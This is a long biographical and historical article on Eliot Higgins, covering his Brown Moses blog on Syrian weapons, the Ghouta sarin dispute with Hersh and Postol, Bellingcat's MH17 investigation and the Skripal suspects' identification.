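# Eliot Higgins: from the Brown Moses blog to Bellingcat and the debate on AI-generated images

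## War videos: the Brown Moses blog and weapons in Syria, 2012 to 2014

Eliot Higgins (born 1979) is a British investigator who founded the investigative group Bellingcat in July 2014. Before that he wrote the Brown Moses blog, where he identified the weapons of the Syrian civil war from videos that fighters and activists had posted on YouTube. He worked from his home in Leicester on a laptop, knew no Arabic and had no training in weapons, but newspapers, human rights groups and government departments came to rely on him. He helped to make open-source investigation popular. In this method, investigators rely on material anyone can access, such as posted videos, maps and satellite images, and show their steps so that others can check them.

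The second half of that definition matters as much as the first, because intelligence agencies can also use YouTube videos. Higgins put the video, the matching satellite image and his reasoning on one page, so a reader who disagreed could point to the step that failed. This kind of checking became harder in his later work, first when Bellingcat turned to bought and leaked records, and then when image generators began to produce pictures that look like evidence of events that never happened.

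### From comment threads to a method

Higgins's early jobs had little to do with weapons or war. Bianca Bosker reports in *Weapon of Mass Detection*, a profile from late 2013, that he dropped out of a media studies degree and that his jobs included entering data for Barclays bank, managing invoices, helping asylum seekers find housing and reviewing orders for a lingerie maker. In his spare time he argued online, posting about 10,000 times in a little over two years to a thread on the Libyan revolution at the web forum Something Awful and leaving some 4,700 comments on The Guardian's site. He attributed this to "boredom at work more than anything".

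Higgins found his method in one of those arguments, in 2011, when a Guardian commenter challenged him to prove that a video of a protest came from Libya. He answered with satellite images and social media posts.

Newsrooms had decent reasons to avoid such footage. One Syrian opposition group posted a clip purportedly showing a government helicopter falling from the sky, but the helicopter was Russian and had been filmed during the war in Chechnya. Yezid Sayigh, an analyst at the Carnegie Middle East Center, told Bosker that he did not have time to learn which sources were credible. Higgins dealt with this problem by checking the footage itself rather than trying to judge whether the person who filmed it was honest.

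The main check is geolocation, finding where a picture was taken by matching what it shows with maps, satellite images or other pictures. The investigator lists the fixed features in the frame (a minaret, a bend in the road, an empty plot between two blocks of flats), sketches how they would look from above, and searches satellite images for the same arrangement. One matching feature proves little, since many streets have a mosque. A match of five or six features, in the right order and at the right distances, is hard to get by chance and even harder to fake.

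Chronolocation means working out when an image was taken, often from shadows. The height of an object divided by the length of its shadow gives the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon, so a two-metre post with a two-metre shadow puts the sun at 45 degrees. The direction of the shadow gives the sun's bearing. Investigators normally have to identify the place first, because the calculation depends on it. At a known place, a given angle and bearing usually fit only two dates in the year, one on each side of the solstice, and one time of day on each.

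### The blog

Higgins started the Brown Moses blog in March 2012, taking the name from a Frank Zappa song. He told Exposing the Invisible, a project about digital investigation, that people were posting a great deal from Syria on YouTube and nobody seemed to be looking at it. The war was unusually well suited to research using online videos. Patrick Radden Keefe wrote in a New Yorker profile of Higgins, excerpted in The Dish's *The Self-Taught Weapons Inspector* (2013), that the Syrian government had in effect banned the international press and that more than fifty reporters had died covering the conflict, while all the factions could still get online.

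He settled on weapons partly because he could identify them without understanding the speech in the videos. By March 2013, when Matthew Weaver profiled him in The Guardian, he was going through about 450 YouTube channels a day; by the end of that year, Bosker put the number above 600. He identified each type of weapon against reference material and noted when and where it appeared and who had it. Over months, these notes became a record of which weapons each side had and when it first had them, which no single video could show.

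He also thought text was too easy to fake to be trusted, and so were casualties, since anyone can wrap a bandage round a head. He considered an unexploded bomb stuck in somebody's house much harder to stage. In August 2013 he debunked a rumour that pouches of glass tubes, widely photographed in Syria, were proof of a chemical attack. He matched them to a Cold War chemical testing kit for sale on eBay.

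Higgins soon made the findings that established his reputation. In July 2012 he documented cluster bombs, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area and which many countries have outlawed. Bosker credits him as the first to identify Syria's use of them, which the Syrian government denied. At the end of August 2012 he wrote about barrel bombs, improvised containers of explosive that government helicopters dropped on towns. The first reports of them appeared at about the same time. Early in 2013 he noticed that rebel groups had Croatian-made weapons that were new to the war. The New York Times followed this up, reported that Saudi Arabia had been supplying the rebels, and acknowledged that Higgins had given it a key tip. Channel 4's *Brown Moses* (2013) added that some of the weapons had reached Islamist fighters.

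The Croatian story also shows the limits of video evidence. Higgins could use clips to establish that a certain kind of launcher was in a certain part of Syria by a certain month, and which group was carrying it. He couldn't use them to establish who had paid for the weapons, which the Times had to learn from officials.

Experts praised the blog early. C. J. Chivers, the New York Times war reporter, wrote in the summer of 2012 that many people relied on its daily work whether they admitted it or not. Peter Bouckaert of Human Rights Watch called Higgins among the best at monitoring weapons in Syria. Amnesty International said the blog played a vital part in proving that the government was firing ballistic missiles, and used its information to send a research mission. Funding was more limited. In *The growth of the Brown Moses blog*, Townend (2013) reported around 140,000 page views a month,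 up from 40,000 at the start of the year, £6,401 from a crowdfunding appeal meant to support Higgins for six months, and a grant from the campaign group Avaaz.

### Ghouta, 21 August 2013

In the early hours of 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin landed in Ghouta, a belt of rebel-held suburbs around Damascus, and killed hundreds of people. President Obama had called the use of chemical weapons a red line, so who had fired the rockets was directly relevant to whether the United States would go to war.

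That morning, Higgins first gathered nearly 200 videos of victims and sent them to chemical weapons specialists. They thought a nerve agent was likely but could not be sure. Footage of patients could not rule out other explanations, such as a conventional shell hitting a store of chemicals. He therefore turned to the munition remnants, the parts of a rocket, bomb or shell left after it lands, which an investigator can use to identify its type.

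The remnants in the eastern suburbs of Zamalka and Ein Tarma were long tubes with fins at one end, a round plate at the other and red numbers in between. Arms experts did not recognise them. Higgins did, from earlier videos, and by 23 August Global Voices (2013) was relaying his match with remnants from Daraya, Adra and Khalidiya. He named the thing UMLACA, for "unidentified munition linked to alleged chemical attacks"; its real name turned out to be Volcano. Activists then photographed one rocket in detail with a tape measure beside it, and Higgins, in *Piecing together open source evidence from the Syrian Sarin attacks*, sets out what he and a private forum of military experts worked out from the pictures:

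- The rocket was mostly intact, so the warhead held only a small charge, enough to break open a thin casing. Its purpose was to release a payload.
- The base of the warhead had two small ports, one with a screw cap. That ruled out a gas and made a solid unlikely, which left a liquid. Sarin, despite the phrase "sarin gas", is a liquid.
- An explosive version of the same rocket existed. It carried black numbers instead of red and lacked the filling port.

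The remnant found in the western suburb of Moadamiyah was different. Higgins copied the United Nations inspectors' measuring tape from a video frame, laid it across the image of the rocket and got a width of 140 mm. That matched the M14, a Soviet-designed artillery rocket that reference works list as having a sarin warhead.

Footage of launches gave better evidence of who used these rockets than the earlier videos of remnants, which came from opposition activists who naturally blamed the government. On 29 August, The Rogue Adventurer's *Alleged CW munitions in Syria fired from Iranian Falaq-2 type launchers* (2013) analysed a video that appeared to show government forces loading and firing a rocket of this family, and Higgins posted another in which the crew wore the red berets of the Republican Guard. Once the threat of American air strikes had passed, pro-government channels began posting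 videos of the launchers in use. These are stronger evidence than the rest, because the people who posted them had no wish to help the case against the army.

He was also sceptical of footage that implicated the rebels. An anonymous tipster sent him videos that purported to show the rebel group Liwa al-Islam firing the chemical rockets. The group normally produced polished films, but these were blurry phone clips with its flags hung everywhere, and the men wore T-shirts while supposedly handling a poison that kills through the skin. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but they do not prove the videos were faked.

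The United Nations (2013) published the inspectors' report on 16 September. It confirmed the essentials, citing "clear and convincing evidence" of rockets carrying sarin. The inspectors measured the larger rocket's warhead at about 36 cm across, estimated its capacity at 56 litres, plus or minus six, and judged that the weapon matched a 330 mm artillery rocket. Of 34 patients who gave blood, one laboratory found signs of sarin in 29 and the other in 31. The evidence for the M14 was weaker than for the Volcano. Nearly all the patients in Moadamiyah tested positive, but neither laboratory found intact sarin in the thirteen environmental samples from there, only breakdown products in some of them. The inspectors had two hours in Moadamiyah and five and a half in the eastern suburbs, and they warned that people had already moved fragments. Their task was to establish whether anyone had used chemical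 weapons, and they did not name a culprit.

Higgins did so on or around the same day. In *Who Was Responsible For The August 21st Attack?*, Brown Moses (2013), he wrote that he had not seen rebels with either rocket in eighteen months and that the evidence for their guilt was very poor. He added that "evidence does not automatically equal proof" and left readers to decide. Human Rights Watch (2013) credited his investigation in its report on the attack.

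### Hersh, Postol and Lloyd

The best-known challenge came from Seymour Hersh, the American reporter who had exposed the My Lai massacre in Vietnam. In "Whose sarin?", published by the London Review of Books in December 2013, he accused the Obama administration of cherry-picking intelligence and suggested that the jihadist group al-Nusra could have made the sarin. Higgins replied in Foreign Policy a day later, in 1,700 words to Hersh's 5,000 by the count in Al-Bab's *Investigating chemical weapons in Syria* (2013). In *The Red Line and the Rat Line*, Hersh (2014) went further, relying largely on an unnamed former intelligence official. He wrote that Turkey had been helping al-Nusra to develop chemical weapons, and that the British defence laboratory at Porton Down had tested sarin from the attack and found that it did not match Syrian army stocks. Theodore Postol, a weapons specialist at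 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Richard Lloyd, a warhead expert and former UN inspector, supplied the technical arguments.

Higgins had no answer to the part of Hersh's argument about what the White House knew and how it presented it, and he granted that it was worth exploring. He disputed Hersh's account of the rocket, which Hersh had treated as improvised and therefore probably the rebels' work. In his second reply, *Seymour Hersh's Volcano Problem* (Brown Moses, 2014), he pointed to videos of government forces firing Volcano rockets since late 2012 and noted that Hersh had not mentioned the rockets' history. Postol and Lloyd thought this settled nothing. Postol said in Foreign Policy in Focus' *Scientists Support Seymour Hersh* that a modest machine shop could make the rockets, and Lloyd said the rebels had production lines of their own.

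They had a point, because people running a secret operation would be unlikely to post it on YouTube. Still, rebels filmed nearly everything in this war, so the lack of any rebel video of a Volcano is some evidence that they didn't use the rocket. The amount of sarin is harder to explain. Higgins had pictures of at least eight Volcanoes from that night and reports of more than twelve. At 50 to 60 litres each, eight to twelve rockets would have held between 400 and 720 litres of sarin mixture. Anyone staging the attack would have had to copy the government's rocket down to its nuts, bolts and numbering, bring about a dozen copies into besieged suburbs, and fill them with hundreds of litres of nerve agent.

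The critics' strongest argument concerned the rocket's range. Higgins had located the impact site of one Volcano rocket, numbered 197, by sketching the buildings behind it and searching satellite maps for the same layout. He judged that it had come from the north and pointed out that the army's 155th Brigade had a missile base six to eight kilometres in that direction. Lloyd and Postol then calculated that a rocket that blunt could fly only about 2 to 2.5 kilometres. If they were right, it could not have come from the base or from the launch areas in the American government's account. In a letter printed in the London Review of Books' *Letters* (2014), they complained that Higgins had "changed his facts" whenever new technical information threatened his conclusion.

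Higgins had changed his proposed launch site and accepted the shorter range. A separate video supported that range by showing a Volcano's launch and impact in a single shot. The bang came nearly six seconds after the flash, which at 340 metres a second gives a distance of about two kilometres. In November 2013 Brown Moses (2013) argued that the army had still been within range. ANNA News, a Russian-language channel embedded with government troops, had released more than twenty videos of an offensive between the districts of Jobar and Qaboun that summer. Higgins geolocated these videos and rebel videos of attacks on army checkpoints, and used them to map a strip of government-held land that the American map had left unmarked. All the reported impact sites lay within 2.5 kilometres of land held by the army. Satellite images from 24 August 2013, which Google added to its public archive only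 in late 2014, showed tanks at the checkpoints.

Readers can reasonably be wary that the proposed launch site changed while the conclusion did not, but the evidence for the new site was independent of the evidence for the old one. Much of it was filmed by the government's own side, and later satellite images could have ruled out the site but did not. Lloyd and Postol remained unpersuaded, holding that usable impact data existed for only one rocket and that the pattern of impacts would have required a range of well over five kilometres from that strip. Higgins counted five precisely located impacts, three of them with a rough direction, all pointing north. The two sides agreed on direction and disagreed with the UN inspectors, who had one rocket arriving from a little north of due west. Lloyd and Postol also wrote that they did not claim to know who was behind the attack, a caution that Hersh's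 readers often missed.

The chemical evidence did more than the geometric evidence to establish who was responsible for the Ghouta attack. Al-Bab's *How Seymour Hersh accidentally debunked his own reporting about chemical weapons* (2023) traces the later findings. The Syrian government stored its sarin as two components and mixed them shortly before use with hexamine, which made the product less corrosive. Investigators found nobody else who used hexamine that way. They later obtained samples of one component, DF, from the government's stocks and identified other impurities, including hexafluorophosphate (PF6), a compound of phosphorus and fluorine. The same impurities turned up after the sarin attack on Khan Sheikhoun in 2017, which the investigators took as a strong indicator that the sarin there and in earlier incidents came from the state's stockpile. The laboratory tables in the UN's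 2013 report already list both hexamine and PF6 in samples from Ghouta. Hexamine alone would be weak evidence, since it is also used in fuel and explosives, but the two together are much stronger evidence. Rebels could still have used sarin stolen from the stockpile, but the Syrian government itself ruled this out by insisting that it had never lost any.

Hersh weakened his own side of the argument in 2023, when he published in full the American intelligence paper of June 2013 from which he had quoted a few lines. The paper described a serious plot by men linked to al-Nusra and al-Qaeda in Iraq, but it also stated that the two chemists, by then under arrest, "had not produced sarin yet". The attack on Ghouta two months later used several hundred litres of it.

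For years Hersh would not change his position, and he dismissed Higgins as "a couch potato" in an interview with Prospect. In *Cover-Up*, the documentary by Laura Poitras and Mark Obenhaus that opened in December 2025, Hersh concedes that he misjudged Bashar al-Assad and got the Syria story wrong, as Lozano (2025) reports in *How Laura Poitras Finds the Truth*. Hochschild (2026), in *The Endless Scoops of Seymour Hersh*, quotes him as saying of Assad, "I thought he was OK." By 2026 the dispute between Hersh and Higgins was over in substance, and Higgins had been right about the main point.

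He had been right about the army. The videos establish the type of rocket, several of the places where it fell and the night it fell there. Together with the map of army positions and the chemistry, they point to government forces. Nobody filmed the order, so an investigator would need intercepted calls, documents or a witness from inside the chain of command to learn who gave it. In August 2026, with Assad in exile, Schulman (2026) found in *‘Unfortunately, I am still alive’* that the survivors in Ghouta were still living with their injuries and without any hint of justice.

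## Photographs and satellite images: the founding of Bellingcat and flight MH17

In the summer of 2014 Higgins was still arguing about Ghouta, and he wanted a site that did not depend on one man. On 1 July Brown Moses (2014) announced Bellingcat, with a crowdfunding campaign to begin on 14 July. Writers who already worked with open sources would publish their investigations there, and readers could learn the methods from guides and case studies. The teaching mattered to Higgins because at one event after another he had watched somebody demonstrate a useful tool to a room of eager journalists, who then went home and forgot about it.

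Peter Jukes, a writer best known for live-tweeting Britain's phone-hacking trial, suggested the name Bellingcat. It comes from a fable in which mice decide to hang a bell on a dangerous cat so they can hear it coming, then realise none of them knows how. Higgins told Journalism.co.uk, in *Brown Moses launches open-source investigations site* (2014), that part of the site's purpose was to teach people how to bell the cat.

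Sources give the launch date as either 14 or 15 July, but the evidence for 14 July is better. Higgins had named that day in advance, and *Digging deeper* (Chimbelu, 2014), an interview that Deutsche Welle published on 16 July, confirms it. The Moscow Times (2016) gives 15 July, which may come from *What is Bellingcat* (Brown Moses, 2014), a post of that date in which Higgins wrote that he had launched the campaign "this week".

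Higgins launched Bellingcat three days before flight MH17 was downed on 17 July, though it is also often said that he launched it afterwards. In the Deutsche Welle interview, published the day before the crash, he was already explaining that Ukraine would be harder than Syria because Syrian groups posted their footage on a few known pages, while Ukrainians posted theirs all over the internet. The confusion about the launch date is understandable, since only donors could use the early version of the site. Online Journalism Blog's *Verifying video and other information* (2014) reported on 13 August that it was now open to everyone.

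The same post put the sum raised at almost £50,000, against a target of £47,000. Higgins recalled "just under £60,000" in Bellingcat's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), but the figure from the time is more likely to be right. He may have been thinking of his second Kickstarter campaign, in 2017, which had a goal of £60,000 and raised £68,557 from 1,595 backers, according to BackerKit's *Bellingcat the home of online investigations*.

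### A photograph from Torez

Flight MH17 was flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur when a missile hit it over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army. All 298 people on board died. Within hours, people were sharing pictures of a Buk, a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft missile system mounted on a tracked vehicle. One photograph showed a Buk on a trailer, supposedly in Torez, a separatist-held town near the crash site. Ukraine's security service released it as evidence of Russian involvement but did not reveal who had taken it, so sceptics had little reason to accept it.

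Aric Toler, a Russian-speaking American who posted his work on Bellingcat, found the place. *Malaysia Airlines MH17 crash* (Buncombe and Milmo, 2014) describes how he did it. He noticed the sign of a hardware shop called Stroidom and used Google searches and court records to find an address for it in Torez. A shop can move or have several branches, so he looked for pictures of this one and found dashcam videos from a local driver who had passed it. He then matched the streets in the videos with online maps, which gave him the coordinates and the launcher's direction of travel.

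Once the location was known, Higgins used the shadows to estimate the time. In *Building expertise through UGC verification*, a handbook chapter on checking material that members of the public post, he explains that he worked out the camera's exact position and, from that, the direction of the shadows. He then used SunCalc, a website that shows the sun's position over a map at any hour, and got a time of about 12:30 pm.

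This method could not establish the date, because the sun follows almost the same path on neighbouring days. Toler admitted that he had no irrefutable proof that the photograph came from 17 July and could say only that he had found no earlier copy. The oldest copy the Bellingcat team found was posted at 8:09 that evening, nearly four hours after the crash. Three tweets without pictures, posted at 12:07, 12:15 and 12:26 pm, were better evidence. They described a missile launcher and its escort passing through Torez, and they appeared hours before the crash, so they could not have been written to explain it.

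When Buncombe and Milmo visited the spot on 22 July, residents told them that they had seen no launcher and called the photograph a hoax. The closest they came to confirmation was a second-hand account from a betting-shop worker, whose colleague had "heard something heavy passing by". Reporters from The Guardian and BuzzFeed were in Torez on the same day and found people who had seen the launcher. Some locals later told journalists that they risked retribution from the separatists for talking about the launch, so the denials should count for less than the tweets.

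### The route and the field

Higgins, Toler and others did the same for each picture they could find. Bellingcat's *Origin of the Separatists' Buk* (2014) and its later summary, *MH17* (2015), set out the route. Flight MH17 came down at about 4:20 pm.

| Place | Approximate time | Evidence for the time |
|---|---|---|
| Donetsk | 10 to 11 am, 17 July | Shadows in a photograph in the magazine Paris Match; posts by residents |
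| Zuhres | 11:40 am | A tweet, since deleted, about a video; the team could not verify it |
| Torez | 12:30 pm | Shadows; three tweets |
| Snizhne | 1:30 pm | Shadows; a sighting by Associated Press reporters |
| Luhansk | Early on 18 July | The word of Ukraine's Interior Ministry, which released the video |

The Associated Press sighting is especially valuable because the agency published it before the crash. In Snizhne the launcher had left its trailer and was driving south, towards open farmland. A photograph posted on Twitter a few hours after the crash showed a smoke trail that pointed to the same farmland. Two reporters, Roland Oliphant of The Daily Telegraph and Christopher Miller of Mashable, found a field there with a burnt corner, in line with the smoke. A satellite image from 16 July shows the corner still unburnt.

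The Luhansk video showed the Buk back on its trailer with three missiles instead of four. At a press conference on 21 July, the Russian Defence Ministry called the video a fake filmed in Krasnoarmeysk, a town under Ukrainian control, and cited an address on a roadside billboard as proof. Bellingcat geolocated the billboard to separatist-held Luhansk, and a resident photographed it and found that the text was not what the ministry had claimed.

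The trailer had a phone number on its side. When journalists called the number, the owner told them that separatists had taken over his yard and that the truck was the only one of its kind in the area. A satellite image from 11:08 am on 17 July shows the yard without the trailer.

### From the launcher to the 53rd Brigade

None of this showed where the Buk had come from. Ukraine's army also had Buks, and Germany's foreign intelligence service concluded in October 2014 that the separatists had captured theirs from a Ukrainian base, according to VICE's *New Report Offers More Evidence Separatists Used a Russian Missile to Shoot Down MH17*. A month later, a six-person Bellingcat team including Higgins and Toler argued that the Buk had come from Russia.

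They based this on videos of a military convoy that drove from Kursk, in western Russia, to Millerovo, near the Ukrainian border, between 23 and 25 June. People along the route had posted the videos on various sites without knowing they mattered. The team geolocated the first few, predicted which roads the convoy had taken between those places, and searched social media for the names of towns on the way, along with words such as "convoy" and "missile". They found 16 videos in all. Eight showed a launcher whose three-digit number began with 3 and ended with 2. The middle digit had worn away, so the team called the launcher "Buk 3×2".

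The Paris Match photograph showed the same side of the Buk in Donetsk. Somebody had obscured most of its number, but what remained was in the right position, as were a transport marking and a white mark that looked like an accidental splash of paint on the side skirt, the rubber strip above the tracks. Side skirts also tear and bend with use, so each has its own outline, and these two outlines matched except at one point. The team reasoned that the skirt might be sticking outwards there, which would distort the outline when they flattened a photograph taken at an angle, and videos from Russia showed a tear in exactly that place.

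Bellingcat called the probability of a match very high, but nobody had calculated it. The team compared the Donetsk launcher with other Russian and Ukrainian Buks and found no close match, but the comparison included only launchers that people had happened to photograph. A fairer test came in October 2017, when the Joint Investigation Team (JIT), the Dutch-led group of police and prosecutors investigating the crash, released a new photograph of the launcher's right side. In *JIT Publishes New Photograph of Buk 332 from Day of MH17 Downing* (2017), Bellingcat matched the photograph with one video from Russia and another from Torez. By then, Bellingcat had identified the missing digit as another 3.

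Soldiers' own posts linked the convoy to the 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade, based near Kursk. On 25 June a member of the brigade had posted a photograph of several Buks and a transporter whose number plate also appears in the convoy videos. Others had posted certificates for an exercise that ran from 22 June to 25 July. Over the following year, Bellingcat identified more than 200 soldiers' profiles and used them to work out who did what in the brigade.

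Bellingcat gave most of that research only to the JIT. Higgins explained to Garnett (2020), in *We aren't telling you what we think*, that an officer would delete his profile as soon as Bellingcat published it, so the police needed time to save a copy first. This was a sensible exception to his rule of showing every step, but readers had to take part of the work on trust.

### The Russian satellite images

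At its press conference of 21 July, the Russian Defence Ministry also presented satellite images to suggest that a Ukrainian Buk had fired the missile. According to the ministry, one pair showed that a launcher had left a Ukrainian base north of Donetsk by 17 July, and another image showed two launchers in a field south of the village of Zaroshchenske that day. Bellingcat's *Forensic Analysis of Satellite Images Released by the Russian Ministry of Defense* (2015), published at the end of May, concluded that the ministry had given false dates and altered the pictures with Photoshop. The evidence for the false dates is much better than that for the alterations.

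Bellingcat's case for alteration relied largely on error level analysis. Saving a picture as a JPEG discards some detail. An analyst saves the picture again at a known quality and measures how much each part changes. If somebody has pasted in a piece with a different compression history, it may change by a different amount from the rest. In the image of the base, a cloud on the right stood out in this way. A similar cloud in a Google Earth image did not, and Bellingcat judged it highly likely that somebody had added the first one.

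Jens Kriese, a German specialist in image forensics, told Der Spiegel that this was not a robust method and could not show whether the images were fakes. His criticism of the test was sound. Sharp edges, smooth surfaces and repeated saving also affect the result, and the ministry had used Photoshop to shrink the file and save it again at 75 per cent quality. A single comparison cloud was also a weak control. The trace of Photoshop in the file proved little, because the ministry had openly added labels. Bellingcat should not have written that its analysis "clearly and undoubtedly" demonstrated digital alteration.

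Bellingcat dated the images by comparing them with other satellite pictures, without relying on the disputed test. The ministry's pictures of the base showed a large patch of vegetation, but in Google Earth's archive the patch had gone by 2 July and was still missing on 21 July. To rule out a mistake in Google's dates, Bellingcat raised money from supporters, and Kyiv Post's *Bellingcat* (2015) reports that it bought 25 square kilometres of imagery from DigitalGlobe. Bellingcat (2015) calculated that this picture was taken within 36 minutes of the time on the ministry's image of 17 July. The DigitalGlobe picture showed neither the vegetation nor the patches of worn grass seen in the ministry's images, and worn grass does not recover in 36 minutes. Higgins told IEEE Spectrum, in *Bellingcat Crowdsources Spycraft, Scales Up Sleuthing*, that the Russian picture was six weeks older than the ministry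 had claimed.

The ministry had also said that MH17 swerved off course, but the flight path in the Dutch Safety Board's preliminary report contradicted this. It had said that radar showed a Ukrainian fighter nearby, but experts who examined the data for the Dutch broadcaster NOS thought it more likely to be falling wreckage. Higgins pointed out to Garnett that in 2016 Russia produced radar data it had previously described as lost, and now said that nothing had been near the airliner. In June 2015 the Russian manufacturer Almaz-Antey argued that the missile was a 9M38M1, a type it said Russia had sold off abroad. Bellingcat found missiles with the same long fins on launchers at a Russian military parade in Chita.

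Disproving these claims did not alone show who shot down the plane, since a government may lie for many reasons. The case against Russia rested on evidence about the route, the field and the convoy.

### What the official investigations added

In September 2016 the JIT announced that a Buk missile fired from farmland near Pervomaiskyi, south of Snizhne, had brought down MH17, and that the launcher had come from Russia and returned there afterwards. In May 2018 it named the 53rd Brigade as the launcher's unit, three and a half years after Bellingcat had. The confirmation was only partly independent, because Bellingcat had been passing its material to the JIT. But the JIT also had evidence that no volunteer could have obtained, including intercepted calls, phone-mast data and fragments of the missile. Higgins told Garnett he was fascinated to learn at the start of the trial that prosecutors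 had a witness who had apparently been at a guard post next to the launch site.

In November 2022 the District Court of The Hague convicted the Russians Igor Girkin and Sergey Dubinsky and the Ukrainian Leonid Kharchenko of murder and of causing the crash, and sentenced them to life in prison. None of them attended the trial. The judges found that the three had helped to bring in and deploy the Buk, and acquitted a fourth man, Oleg Pulatov, for lack of evidence of his part in it. Photographs of a launcher on a road could not show what each man knew and contributed, so the court needed the calls between them. The crew probably mistook the airliner for a military aircraft, but the court ruled that this was no excuse, because the separatists were not entitled to shoot at military aircraft either.

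In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the downing of MH17. It did not need to decide whether a Russian soldier or a separatist had fired the missile, because it found Russia responsible for the conduct of both. Neither the police nor the courts have publicly identified the crew that fired the missile, and the JIT had failed to do so before it suspended its investigation in February 2023.

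### Growth, funding and the CIA charge

Bellingcat began with Higgins and eight volunteers, according to The Moscow Times. In the foreword to Bellingcat's *2019 Annual Report* (2022), he describes its growth from a one-man organisation into a complex one, including a major restructuring that gave it the Dutch tax status for public-benefit bodies. It is based in Amsterdam and had about 40 staff in 2025. It also continued to teach, through paid workshops and a student investigation hub at Utrecht University. Higgins is no longer in charge of everything. *Eliot Higgins*, an interview by the Greek journalism organisation iMEdD, gives his title as founder and creative director.

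The MH17 work also changed how Bellingcat handles footage. When the European Court of Human Rights asked for its material, Bellingcat had to spend a great deal of time rewriting its articles so that they could be used as evidence. It has since developed a procedure for archiving and analysing footage to the standard of international courts. In the Open Society Foundations' 2024 interview *How Open Source Evidence Is Challenging Abuses, Atrocities, and Disinformation*, Higgins said that Bellingcat had been sharing such work on Ukraine with the International Criminal Court.

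The accusation that Bellingcat was a tool of Western intelligence grew as the group did, and Russian officials made it repeatedly. Critics pointed to its grants from the National Endowment for Democracy, a foundation funded by the US Congress, and to Higgins's ties with the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank that takes money from Western governments. He co-wrote the Atlantic Council's *Hiding in Plain Sight* (May 2015), a report on Russian forces in Ukraine, and was a senior fellow at the council's Digital Forensic Research Lab from 2016 to 2019. Journalism.co.uk's *Bellingcat* (2015) described the report as based entirely on open sources, but the Atlantic Council's own summary says that talks with Ukrainian officials and a fact-finding mission also informed it.

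Higgins told iMEdD that the charge was "complete nonsense" and that the endowment's money had paid for training journalists. He thought people used the charge as an excuse not to engage with the evidence. Former CIA officials had praised Bellingcat in Foreign Policy for findings they could present to Russian diplomats without exposing their own sources. The praise annoyed Higgins because his accusers now treated it as proof.

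Useful findings are not evidence that Bellingcat has a secret employer, and funding does not alter physical facts such as the location of a hardware shop in Torez. However, a funder could influence which subjects an organisation has the time and staff to investigate, and checking the published work would not reveal that influence. Higgins replied that Bellingcat also writes about Israel and the United States.

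Bellingcat's *Fundraising Policy* (2022) reserves the right to refuse money that might undermine the organisation's independence. Higgins later described a stricter rule to iMEdD, under which Bellingcat no longer accepts money from governments or from organisations that get all or much of their funding from governments. He acknowledged that Bellingcat could afford this because it had income from lotteries, family foundations, small donors and workshop fees, while many newsrooms in poorer countries had far fewer alternatives.

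## Bought and leaked records: the Skripal suspects, the 2021 book and the honours

On 4 March 2018, Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia collapsed on a bench in Salisbury, in the south of England. Skripal was a former officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. A Russian court had convicted him of treason, and he had come to Britain in a prisoner exchange in 2010. Somebody had put Novichok, a nerve agent first made in the Soviet Union, on the handle of his front door. He and Yulia survived. On 30 June Dawn Sturgess, who lived in Salisbury, sprayed her wrists with Novichok from a bottle she took for perfume. Her partner had given it to her, and he had probably found it in a bin or on the street. She died eight days later. Hughes (2025), the retired judge who led the public inquiry into her death, wrote in *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess* that he was sure the poison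 in both cases came from one batch and that the Russian state had made it.

In September 2018, British prosecutors charged two Russians with attempted murder. *Salisbury Poisoning Suspect Named As Russian Colonel* reported that the prosecutors charged the men under the names Alexander Petrov and Ruslan Boshirov and described them as undercover GRU officers. Vladimir Putin replied on 12 September that the men were civilians. The next day, the men told the Russian state channel RT that they had gone to Salisbury as tourists.

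Higgins's earlier methods were of little use here. The police already had security-camera footage showing where the two men had been and when, and searches for other pictures of their faces online found nothing. To identify them, Bellingcat needed records that the Russian state does not publish. It got many of them through probiv, the Russian black market in personal data taken from official and company databases. Higgins told iMEdD that his colleague Christo Grozev, a Bulgarian investigator, had the idea and did the buying. Grozev told Spyscape that the team had spent several years following this type of person.

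Bellingcat worked on the case with The Insider, an independent Russian investigative site. Higgins's visible role was to lead Bellingcat, which published the findings, and defend them in public. Pulse Nigeria's *Second Skripal suspect was decorated by Putin* describes him and Grozev presenting the identification of the second suspect at an event in the British parliament.

### From passport numbers to real names

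The first clue came from Fontanka, a news outlet in St Petersburg, which reported that the two men's passport numbers ended in 1294 and 1297. Strangers who apply separately for passports rarely get numbers three apart. Grozev used the numbers to buy the men's registration files.

Bellingcat's *Skripal Poisoning Suspect's Passport Data Shows Link to Security Services* (14 September 2018) described irregularities in Petrov's file. The file listed no addresses or identity documents from before 2009, when he was 30, and did not mention the passport he had used to fly to London. It carried a stamp reading "Do not provide any information" and a handwritten note with a common Russian abbreviation for "top secret". Bellingcat compared it with the files of three other Russians called Alexander Petrov who were born on the same day, 13 July 1979. Those files contained the usual history of old documents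 and addresses.

The stamp also carried a number. Novaya Gazeta suggested that it was a Defence Ministry telephone number, and at least two reporters rang it and reached someone who confirmed this. On 20 September, in Bellingcat's *Skripal Suspects Confirmed as GRU Operatives* (2018), the team cited a 2012 directory that assigned the exchange to the ministry. Many similar numbers belonged to addresses on the Moscow street where the GRU has its headquarters. According to Meduza's *Yeah, it's the GRU HQ, so what* (2018), the team also compared the passports with the cover passport of Eduard Shishmakov, a GRU officer whom Montenegro accuses of trying to organise a coup in 2016. His passport number was 26 places after Petrov's.

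Bellingcat got one detail of this argument wrong. Petrov had started travelling in April 2016 and Shishmakov's passport dated from August, so the team inferred that a special office had issued only 26 passports in those four months. Hughes gives the actual issue dates as 28 July for Boshirov and 2 August for Petrov, who presumably made the April trip on an older passport. Passports from 2011 still support the general idea of a small office. The three that Petrov, Boshirov and a third man received that year span 55 numbers and about nine weeks. If the numbers ran in order, the office was issuing fewer than one passport a day.

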